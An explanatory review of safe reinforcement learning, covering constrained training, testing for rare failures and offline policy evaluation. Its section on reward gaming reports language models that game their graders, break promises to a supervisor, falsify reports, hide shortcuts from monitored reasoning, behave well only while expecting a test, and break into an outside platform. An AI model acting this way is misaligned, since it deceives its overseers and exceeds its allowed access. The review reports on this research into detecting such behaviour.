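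Early results exposed weaknesses in both Lagrangian methods and constrained policy optimization (CPO). In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to a penalty that responds to accumulated past violations, so it rises too late and then overshoots. They reduced these swings by making the penalty also respond to the current violation and its trend. In *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with several kinds of robot, Lagrangian methods were the safest overall, while CPO and its relatives kept more of the reward but were less safe, especially on complex robots.

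Enforcing a safety limit could reduce an agent's return. In a task from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), several agents jointly controlled a four-legged robot under a speed limit. Training without the limit gave a return of about 4,260 and a safety cost of 894. A Lagrangian version of the same algorithm reduced the safety cost to zero and the return to about 2,420. Some of that loss was unavoidable because the robot earned reward for speed, so slowing down reduced its return.

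In their benchmark paper *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks. Most of the methods were Lagrangian or penalty methods, and CPO was not included. In one task, a spider-like robot has to keep certain legs off the ground, with one more leg added at each of three difficulty levels. In another, a simple robot has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The researchers trained each method ten times per task and ran the final policy for 128 episodes. No method was best across the tasks, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved.

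*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on nine industrial planning tasks, such as scheduling power stations, maintaining compressors and blending chemicals. Conventional optimisation software can solve the versions without randomness exactly, so the researchers could compare each agent with the best possible plan. The most reliable of eight algorithms, a Lagrangian method called TRPO-Lag, met the cost limit in five tasks. CPO met it in four and was never the best choice. In three tasks, one on blending and two on production scheduling, no algorithm came within 35% of the best reward while meeting the limit. Ramanujam and colleagues attribute this partly to yes-or-no decisions, because a slight change in an action can make a whole schedule impossible.

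Making an agent safer sometimes reduces its return only slightly. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares a new algorithm with an earlier one on a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal. Violations occurred in 0.48% of episodes with the new algorithm, compared with 6.56% with the earlier one, while the return was 28.61 instead of 30.71. On a task with a racing car, the new algorithm had the lowest violation rate but a lower return.

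Violations during training remain common with the older methods. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method, fluctuated widely and often broke the limit. In *SteinGate* (2026), CPO's costs stayed close to the limit or above it. Both papers introduce competing algorithms, so their authors had less reason to tune the older ones well, but the findings agree with those of Stooke and colleagues. The violations do no harm in a simulator, but they are a strong argument against running these algorithms for the first time on a real machine.

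Average cost also hides individual episodes with high costs. In a car-driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), CPO had an average cost of 16.75 during training, which would meet the limit of 25 that Tomilin and colleagues use. But one episode in ten had a cost of 53 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 73 or more.

A policy can also meet its limit in training and break it in a slightly different environment. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained eight algorithms to manage diabetes in simulated patients. Each policy trained on one patient and then treated nine others with the same diabetes type. The goal was to keep glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time. Seven algorithms achieved this on the training patient, but none did on the unseen patients, where time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points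 lower. It fell from 87.3% to 76.7% for CPO and from 85.3% to 75.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. The eighth algorithm missed the goal even on the training patient.

Kwon and colleagues chose the extreme case of training on one patient to represent scarce data. A developer with more patients could randomise over them. Their remedy was a shield that predicts glucose for the next two hours and makes the policy less likely to choose a dose that leads to a dangerous level. In simulated type 2 patients with insulin pumps, the shield raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 points, to 95%. Without pumps, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 4.5 points but made glucose levels more variable. A simpler shield with fixed rules often did harm. It corrected high glucose with so much insulin that glucose fell too low, then recommended food, and the cycle repeated.

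### How much failure-free testing proves

Suppose an agent completes n test episodes without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

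because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 failure-free episodes. For one in a million, they need about three million.

By the same rule, a policy that never failed in the 128 test episodes Tomilin and colleagues used could still fail in about one in 43 episodes.

Running three million episodes can be practical in simulation. If each lasts a minute, they add up to 5.7 years, but a thousand copies running at normal speed would finish in 50 hours. Tomilin and colleagues report that using graphics processors made training up to 200 times faster than on older benchmarks. Detailed simulations of traffic or the human body are much slower. Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for wide use, since a fleet that completes ten million episodes a day would fail about ten times.

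The calculation's conditions are easy to break. A single failure raises the upper limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Retraining the agent to correct that failure produces a new agent, so earlier episodes no longer count towards the total. Repeating a few road layouts thousands of times does not produce thousands of independent tests. The limit applies to the mix of situations in the simulator, which may differ from the mix the agent meets in use.

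### Searching for rare failures

Testers can estimate an agent's failure rate from fewer episodes by using importance sampling, which concentrates on situations where failure is likely. Suppose that one starting situation in a thousand is dangerous, and that the agent fails in one in a thousand of those and never elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is one in a million. If testers make half of all episodes dangerous, they see a failure about once in 2,000 episodes. Dangerous situations are now 500 times too common, so testers count each failure as 1/500 of a failure, which again gives an estimate of one in a million.

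The saving in test episodes depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. If the agent also fails in one of every 100,000 ordinary situations, its true failure rate is about 11 in a million, but a test with a few thousand ordinary episodes will probably miss those failures. Correct weights make the estimate right on average over many tests, but the estimate from any single test can still be badly wrong.

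*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to find dangerous starting conditions for an agent that almost never fails. The researchers used failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent to train a neural network to predict which starting conditions lead to trouble, then tested the finished agent on such conditions. In simulated driving and humanoid control, the method found failures and estimated their rate orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes or hours instead of days. It works best when the finished agent shares its predecessors' weaknesses, and is less likely to find new ones introduced by further training.

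STARLA, a testing method from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), searches through whole episodes with a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters candidates over several generations. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, describes the steps:

1. The testers run the agent at random to collect a first set of episodes, and train a model to predict which episodes end in failure.
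2. The algorithm scores episodes by their reward, their predicted chance of failure and how certain the agent was of its choices.
3. It joins the start of one episode to the end of another where the agent values its options alike, and makes small changes to some states, such as the angle of a pole.
4. The testers run the resulting episodes to confirm that the agent really fails, and discard those it cannot reproduce.

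In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart without driving off the track. With about 5,400 episodes each, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures and random testing found 1,789. In a second task, with a car in a valley, the figures were 466 and 390. The gains are modest because these agents failed often. Random testing already produced a failure in about a third of the cart episodes, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that occur once in a million. When the agent departs from the planned episode, the testers substitute a similar state, so some of the failures also depend on a slightly wrong sensor reading.

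The failures STARLA found were still useful for diagnosis. Simple rules learned from them identified failing cart episodes with a median precision of nearly 99%. One rule described a cart near the right-hand end of the track with its pole leaning to the right, where the agent can keep the pole up only by driving off the end. Developers can retrain the agent on such situations, which a failure count would not reveal.

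For self-driving cars, much of the danger comes from other drivers. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres when these were most likely to cause a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then corrected for the added danger, so that the test still estimated the crash rate in normal traffic.

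Feng and colleagues tried the method with a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, while a computer added simulated traffic around it. Testing was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic. A thousandfold gain would reduce three million episodes to about 3,000. The correction relies on data about how often human drivers make each manoeuvre, so if sudden lane changes are more common on the road than in those data, the estimated crash rate will be too low.

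### Failures that the simulator does not contain

Searching for failures in a simulator cannot reveal one whose cause the simulator leaves out, no matter how many episodes are run. Suppose an agent completes three million simulated episodes without failing, which suggests with 95% confidence that it fails in at most one episode in a million. If a loose cable blinds its camera in one real episode out of 10,000, and the agent always crashes when this happens, its real failure rate is at least 100 times that limit.

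The diabetes experiments have the same limitation. Kwon and colleagues trained the shield's forecasting model on data from the simulator they later used to test it. Its two-hour forecasts were off by an average of only about 3 mg/dL, but they acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and call for tests with real data.

A simulated failure is often more informative than a simulated success. One crash in a realistic situation is enough to send an agent back to training, whereas success shows only that the agent can handle the situations its developers included. Engineers have to check each failure, because a simulator can produce impossible events, such as a car that stops instantly.

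Developers can add a danger missing from the simulator once they learn of it through hazard analysis or tests on the real system. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend adjusting the simulator after each real-world evaluation and then retraining the policy. Retraining resets the count of failure-free episodes to zero.

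## Experiments on agents that game their reward

Simulated tests measure an agent by a score that its designers defined, and an agent can earn a high score without doing what they wanted. This is called reward gaming or reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a well-known example in 2016, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game drove its boat in circles to collect points instead of racing.

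### Where reward and goal part

A substitute reward, such as the Shanghai insulin agent's score for glucose readings, may work well until someone optimises it. A dangerous dip in glucose that starts and ends between two readings does not lower that agent's score. Doctors have no reason to choose doses that hide dips. But training reinforces whatever scores best, so if hidden dips coincided with better readings, the policy could drift towards them.

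In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately produced reward gaming. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a video game. Some rewards gave the right quantities the wrong weights, some used a different measure for the same idea, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

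In one traffic task, cars had to join a motorway from a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road, so the cars on the motorway did not have to brake.

Some invented figures illustrate how this raises the reward. Suppose 40 cars drive 2 km along the motorway and five more are due to join them for the same distance. If the five merge, they travel at 16 m/s and the other 40 at 20 m/s, so the average speed is 19.6 m/s and the average journey takes 103 seconds. If the five stop instead, the others speed up to 25 m/s and the average speed rises to 22.2 m/s. But once the stopped cars have waited ten minutes, the average journey time is at least 138 seconds.

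As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those cases (three in traffic and one in the pandemic task), it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. Testers who had studied only the smaller agents would have had little warning of these abrupt drops.

Checking in advance that the reward and the goal usually rise together would have missed most of these cases. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between the two in most tasks, including some where the agent gamed its reward. A correlation describes only the behaviour in the sample, and optimisation can move an agent far from that behaviour.

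The glucose experiment counts as a failure only because Pan and colleagues chose the patient's expected cost as the "true" objective, with an emergency visit priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The reward was a medical measure of glucose risk. Larger networks reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive. At those prices, they must have used more than about 4,200 extra units for each emergency visit they prevented. A patient who pays for insulin might object, but a doctor might prefer the larger network.

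### Language models that reason about the grader

Unlike a traffic controller, language models trained by reinforcement learning can reason about how a grader, the automated process that scores their output, will judge them. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward gaming. The spinning boat gamed its reward without any concept of a grader, whereas a coding model may work out that it could rig the tests but refrain because a grader would probably notice. The model then behaves as intended, but perhaps only while it expects to be graded.

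This makes reward-seeking hard to measure. When the grader and the developers want the same thing, a model that serves one behaves exactly like a model that serves the other. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got round the problem by making the two disagree. They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points of a single training run that included no safety training. The method has four steps:

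1. Another language model writes thousands of memos, articles and similar documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers want the opposite.
2. The researchers train one copy of o3 on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same tasks.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy shows the behaviour.

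The gap is the rate of a behaviour in the copy that learned that the grader favours it, minus the rate in the copy that learned that the developers favour it. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences more than the developers'. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model may recognise a preference in its prompt as a test. They gave two parties opposing preferences because, in early trials with only one party, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing.

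The first behaviours were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the training run, whether the opposing party was the developers, the users or a fictional EU law. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The grader's gap grew unevenly, and the evidence for its growth was mixed in two of the four main evaluations.

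Højmark and colleagues then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
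|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described developers who wanted the task finished at all costs. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

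To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known party. The method mostly identified the right party, but the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The researchers also applied the method to models that others had trained to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 points towards the grader, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

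Some training runs may not produce reward-seeking. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not refute the o3 result.

Cheating may be getting rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Under Meinke's distinction between reward gaming and reward-seeking, this suggests that reward gaming has declined, but the models may still be reward-seeking, since a model may stop cheating because it expects to be caught.

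### Side effects of gaming and of punishing it

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it games its reward in production training. Højmark and colleagues cite it, with related work, as evidence that training models to openly game their reward increases misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. A model that learns a shortcut in coding may therefore also misbehave on other tasks. Inoculation prompting partly remedies this by permitting the shortcut in the training instructions, so that the model no longer earns reward for disobeying them. Højmark and colleagues note that unwanted behaviour can still spread.

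Punishing gaming can also go wrong. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words connected with gaming became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with gaming became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

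If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have missed one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of gaming stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions. This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

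### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A natural response to gaming is to vary the training tasks, since a trick that works in one often fails in another. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical account of why some traits spread during training, predicts that with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

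An earlier simulation, *Physics of RL*, illustrates a possible mechanism. In each attempt, the simulated model either uses a skill specific to the task or reasons about what will earn reward. Training strengthens whichever approach scores better, and some of the gain carries over to similar tasks. As the number of tasks grows, all of them reinforce reasoning about reward, which can come to dominate even if it was rare at first. This result assumes that such reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The simulation contained no language models, and the o3 experiment does not test the prediction because it compared earlier with later training, not narrow with varied training.

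Training on varied tasks may also fail to remove reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well on every new task, so training has nothing to correct.

### Checks before an agent leaves training

A high training score should not be enough for an agent to leave training. Developers also need a measure of the true goal that is not part of the reward. For an insulin agent rewarded on seven glucose readings a day, this could be the simulated patient's minute-by-minute glucose, which would show dips between readings. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recalls a language-model run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, so the run would have looked successful from the reward alone.

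A held-out measure needs enough cases to be reliable. In one of Verma's comparisons, a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the sample grew to 500. A held-out measure also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who use it to pick the best of 50 versions have started to optimise it too.

Pan and colleagues suggest training against a range of rewards so that the agent cannot overfit to one. Adding several scores together protects less well, because an agent can make up for failing on one by overdoing another. When an agent games a reward with several parts, Verma recommends giving the reward only if the answer is correct. In a hospital, the equivalent would be to give no credit for saving staff time on a day when a patient's glucose fell too low.

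People should also read or watch high-scoring episodes, because successful gaming produces high scores. An engineer watching the motorway simulation would soon notice the stationary cars. If a reviewer who can recognise gaming finds none in 100 randomly chosen high-scoring episodes, the rate of gaming among such episodes is probably below 3%, by the same calculation as for failure-free tests.

Software is less dependable at detecting agents that game their reward. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 88.9% of the time in a traffic task, but only 45.2% of the time in the pandemic task. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Another detector reached 88.1% in the pandemic task but only 57.1% in a different traffic task.

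Pan and colleagues raise the possibility of training the agent on what their detectors catch, but warn that the detectors would then have to withstand an agent optimising against them. Google's experience supports the more cautious rule of keeping the monitoring signal out of training altogether. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why.

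### Agents that control machines or doses

The findings on reward-seeking hardly apply to an agent like the one in Shanghai, which has no concept of a grader and writes no reasoning that a penalty could distort. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mostly coding.

Pan and colleagues' results are more relevant because their agents controlled cars and insulin, though only in simulation. The Shanghai agent's penalty for straying from doctors' doses gives some protection against this kind of failure, because good readings and good health tend to go together in ordinary practice. But it also leaves the agent less room to improve on the doctors.

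The rule about monitors probably applies to physical machines as well. If developers penalise a robot whenever a proximity alarm sounds, it may learn to keep its distance from people or to approach them from the sensor's blind side. Either behaviour would keep the alarm from sounding, so testers would need a second sensor, not used in training, to tell them apart.

The case is different if a hospital or factory puts a language model in charge of treatments or machinery, because the model would already have tendencies from its earlier training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke, who co-wrote the o3 study, attributes it to a general tendency to pursue high scores. It is an open question whether a tendency formed on coding tasks would also affect dosing. If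 it did, the model might pass a silent trial that it identified as a test, then choose differently once its doses reached patients.

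## Learning and evaluating policies from past records

Simulators leave out dangers that their designers did not think of. Records of past decisions come from the real environment, so they reflect patients' unannounced meals and infections even if nobody wrote these down. But the records cover only the decisions that doctors made, so developers have to infer what would have happened under a different policy.

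### Why offline learning overrates rare actions

Many agents learn by estimating Q, the return to expect from an action. In Q-learning, a common method, every record of a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′ provides a target for the estimate of Q(s, a):

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The target is the observed reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The best action is unknown, so the agent uses the one with the highest estimated value, which is often an overestimate.

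Suppose all 40 doses available to the Shanghai insulin agent had the same true value in some state, and each estimate had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 40 estimates would be about 0.22 too high on average. Targets for earlier states would include 0.9 times this error, and choosing the highest estimate in those states would add more. If this happened in every state, the overestimate would build up to about 2.2, more than twice the highest reward for a single step.

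An agent that learns online may also overestimate the value of a dose, but it then tries the dose, receives a poor reward and lowers its estimate. An agent that learns only from records cannot make this correction, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies as one of the largest obstacles to learning from records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the overrated action may not appear in the records for that state, so the agent extrapolates its value from other actions. Techniques that stabilise online learning reduce the overestimate only slightly, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

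A second problem appears when the agent is in use. If its policy gives larger doses than doctors did, more patients will have low glucose, and the records contain few examples of what to do next.

### Pessimistic learning

Conservative Q-learning deliberately lowers the estimates for actions that the records seldom contain. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced it to obtain estimates that lie below the true values, so that the agent errs towards caution. In simplified notation, training minimises the loss that *Beyond Shallow Behavior* (2025) writes out:

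$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{TD}} + \alpha\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The first term is the usual squared gap between estimates and targets. The bracket is the average estimate over a broad range of actions, μ, minus the average over the actions in the records, D. Reducing it lowers the estimates for actions in μ and raises those for recorded actions. These effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in the records, but the net effect for rare actions is a lower estimate. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

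If the agent stores a separate estimate for each action and the first term is half the squared gap, the penalty lowers each estimate by α(μ/π_b − 1), where π_b is the share of decisions in which doctors chose that action. The table shows an invented example with four doses, equal weight on each in μ, and α = 0.05.

| Dose | Share of doctors' decisions | Change in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | +0.03 |
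| B | 20% | −0.01 |
| C | 9% | −0.09 |
| D | 1% | −1.20 |

With a penalty on actions that are rare in the records, dose D has to look about 1.2 points better than dose A before the agent will choose it. This prevents the agent from acting on a few lucky records. But the penalty depends on how rare an action is, not how harmful it is, so the agent will miss dose D if it really is the best dose and doctors avoid it out of habit.

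Newer methods try to reduce this excess pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses the rewards from several consecutive recorded steps, which keeps the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy. The method consistently outperformed single-step methods on D4RL, a standard collection of offline learning tasks.

Developers still have to choose α. They cannot compare the resulting policies by trying them on patients, and they cannot trust the agent's own estimates of Q, which are the source of the problem. They need a separate way to estimate how well a policy would perform.

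### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, which testers use to estimate rare failures in simulation, can also estimate the value of a new policy, π, from records. It gives more weight to the recorded episodes that π would have been likely to produce. For each decision, the evaluator divides the probability of the recorded action under π by its probability under the behaviour policy, π_b. The weight of the first t decisions is the product of these ratios:

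$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \rho_{1:t} = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_t$$

With n episodes of H decisions each, and G for an episode's return, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{(i)}_{1:H}\, G^{(i)}$$

If the agent always gives the same dose in a given state, any patient who ever received a dose other than the agent's choice has a weight of zero. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) therefore describes the method as picking out the patients whose treatment matched the agent's recommendations.

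Suppose doctors choose the agent's dose 60% of the time. The table shows how quickly matching patients run out in a set of 10,000.

| Decisions per patient | Expected number of matching patients | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 778 | 13 |
| 10 | 60 | 165 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 27,351 |

Each patient in the randomised trial of the insulin agent received about ten decisions. With ten decisions, the estimate would depend on about 60 patients, each counted 165 times. With twenty, the expected number of matching patients is less than one, so the estimate will usually be zero and occasionally very large.

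The estimate is correct on average, but it varies with the number of patients who happen to match. If every matching patient has a return of 5, the estimate is 5.8 when 70 patients match and 4.1 when 50 do. Weighted importance sampling removes this variation by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho^{(i)}_{1:H}\, G^{(i)}}{\sum_i \rho^{(i)}_{1:H}}$$

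Both groups now give an estimate of 5, but the change makes the estimate biased when there are few records. For example, if only one record has a non-zero weight, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's return. The bias disappears as the number of records grows.

Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a reward cannot depend on later actions. It weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point:

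$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} \rho^{(i)}_{1:t}\, r^{(i)}_t$$

In the insulin example, the estimate of the first reward now uses records from 6,000 patients, and the estimate of the fifth uses records from 778. Only the estimate of the tenth still depends on 60 patients. Evaluators can combine this form with the weighted one. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) describes the combination as the most practical estimator in this family.

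### Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation

Fitted Q-evaluation, which *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) introduced, uses no weights. It learns Q for the policy under evaluation through a series of ordinary prediction problems. In each round, the evaluator calculates a target for every record from the previous round's estimates, then fits a new model to these targets:

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s', a')$$

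The policy's value is the average of the final estimates over the patients' starting states, using the actions π would take there. Unlike Q-learning, which searches for the highest estimate, this calculation averages over the policy's actions. It can use every record, including those of patients whose later treatment differed from the agent's choices. But if π often chooses doses that doctors avoided, the result depends on extrapolation. Jiang and Li warn that evaluators generally cannot measure the resulting bias from the data.

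Doubly robust estimation starts with such a model and uses importance weights to correct its errors. It works backwards from the last decision:

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

Here Q̂ is the model's estimate for the recorded action, V̂ is its average estimate for the actions π would take, and D is zero after the last decision. The average of D₁ over all patients is the estimated value of the policy.

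For example, an agent might choose dose A for a single decision where doctors chose it half the time. The model predicts a reward of 0.6 for dose A, but the patients who received it averaged 0.5. Importance sampling assigns a value of 1.0 to a dose A patient with a reward of 0.5, and 0 to every patient on another dose. The doubly robust method assigns them 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. Both methods average 0.5, which corrects the model's error, but the doubly robust values vary much less.

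The probabilities of doctors choosing each treatment are usually unknown, so the evaluator has to estimate them too. The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is right if either the model of rewards or the model of doctors' choices is right. Jiang and Li found it much more accurate than importance sampling on benchmark problems. It reduces variation from the choice of actions, but not from how patients respond. The records used for the final estimate also have to be separate from those used to develop the policy, or the estimate will be biased in the policy's favour.

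### Effective sample size

A large database may contain little information about a particular policy. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted records would be as informative:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the insulin example with ten decisions, 60 patients have equal weights and the rest have zero weight, so the effective sample size is 60. If one of those 60 had 100 times the weight of each of the others, the effective sample size would fall to 2.5. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, the effective sample size was 93.6 for 44,894 patients. That is 0.21% of the patients, while a commonly recommended minimum is 10%.

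The problem gets worse with every added decision. In Rawat's example, the variance of the weights grows from 2.8 over four decisions to 5.8 billion over 64. Estimating this variance from 100,000 simulated episodes wrongly gave a lower figure for 64 decisions than for 32, because the episodes with the largest weights were so rare that none appeared in the sample. A margin of error calculated from the data can therefore be narrow when the estimate is least reliable.

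Over very long episodes, estimates can be unreliable even when the two policies closely agree. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) tested estimators on simulated robots that made up to 1,000 decisions per episode. Per-decision importance sampling and doubly robust estimation were unreliable, even though 90% of the recorded actions came from the policy under evaluation. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the calculations often produced numbers too large for the computer to represent. The paper recommends being highly sceptical of any conclusion drawn at that point.

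If the recorded state contains everything that affects the future, evaluators can weight each state by how much more often it would occur under the new policy, as Rawat explains, instead of multiplying ratios over the whole episode. When the state is incomplete, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially with the number of decisions, according to *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026). Hospital records are rarely close to complete, so evaluations of long treatments need either a policy similar to the doctors' own or a much shorter horizon.

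### Unmeasured confounding

More records reduce random error, but they do not correct for unrecorded reasons behind past decisions. Statisticians call such a reason an unmeasured confounder if it also affects the outcome.

Suppose that half of all patients are frail, that their records omit this and that the dose has no effect on any patient's return. Frail patients have an average return of 0.4 and the others 0.8. Doctors notice frailty at the bedside and give the high dose to 20% of frail patients and 80% of the others. In the records, patients on the high dose average 0.72 and those on the low dose 0.48. A policy of always giving the high dose therefore appears to raise the average return from 0.6 to 0.72, although the true average would stay at 0.6.

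Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation would all give 0.72, because they use the same incomplete records. With a million patients, the estimate would have a tiny margin of error but still be wrong. If the high dose were slightly harmful to frail patients, evaluators relying on this estimate would recommend a policy that injures them.

Random assignment, as in the first HeartSteps deployment, prevents hidden traits from influencing who receives which action. When doctors made the decisions, evaluators can ask them what they consider that the record leaves out. Evaluators can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a policy's apparent gain.

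### Testing a policy against the baseline

Even without confounding, a policy may look better than the baseline because of a few lucky records. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, built an algorithm that proposes a new policy only if it passes a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. The user sets a minimum expected return, normally that of the baseline policy, and the largest acceptable probability, δ, of getting a policy that falls short of it. A typical choice for δ is 5%.
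2. The algorithm puts one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
3. It searches the training set for a single candidate, the policy with the highest estimated return among those it predicts will pass the test.
4. It uses importance sampling on the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
5. It returns the candidate if this bound is at least the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

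The algorithm uses some of the records to choose a candidate policy and saves the rest to test it. If it instead tested 20 bad policies on the same records, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Testing a single candidate on the saved records limits a bad policy's chance of passing to 5%.

The training set is small, so the search can settle on a policy that fits chance patterns in the data. To prevent this, the algorithm can mix the candidate policy with the existing one. At a mixing level of 50%, an action that the existing policy takes 40% of the time has a probability between 20% and 70% in the mixed policy. The algorithm chooses the level by testing how mixed policies perform on parts of the training set.

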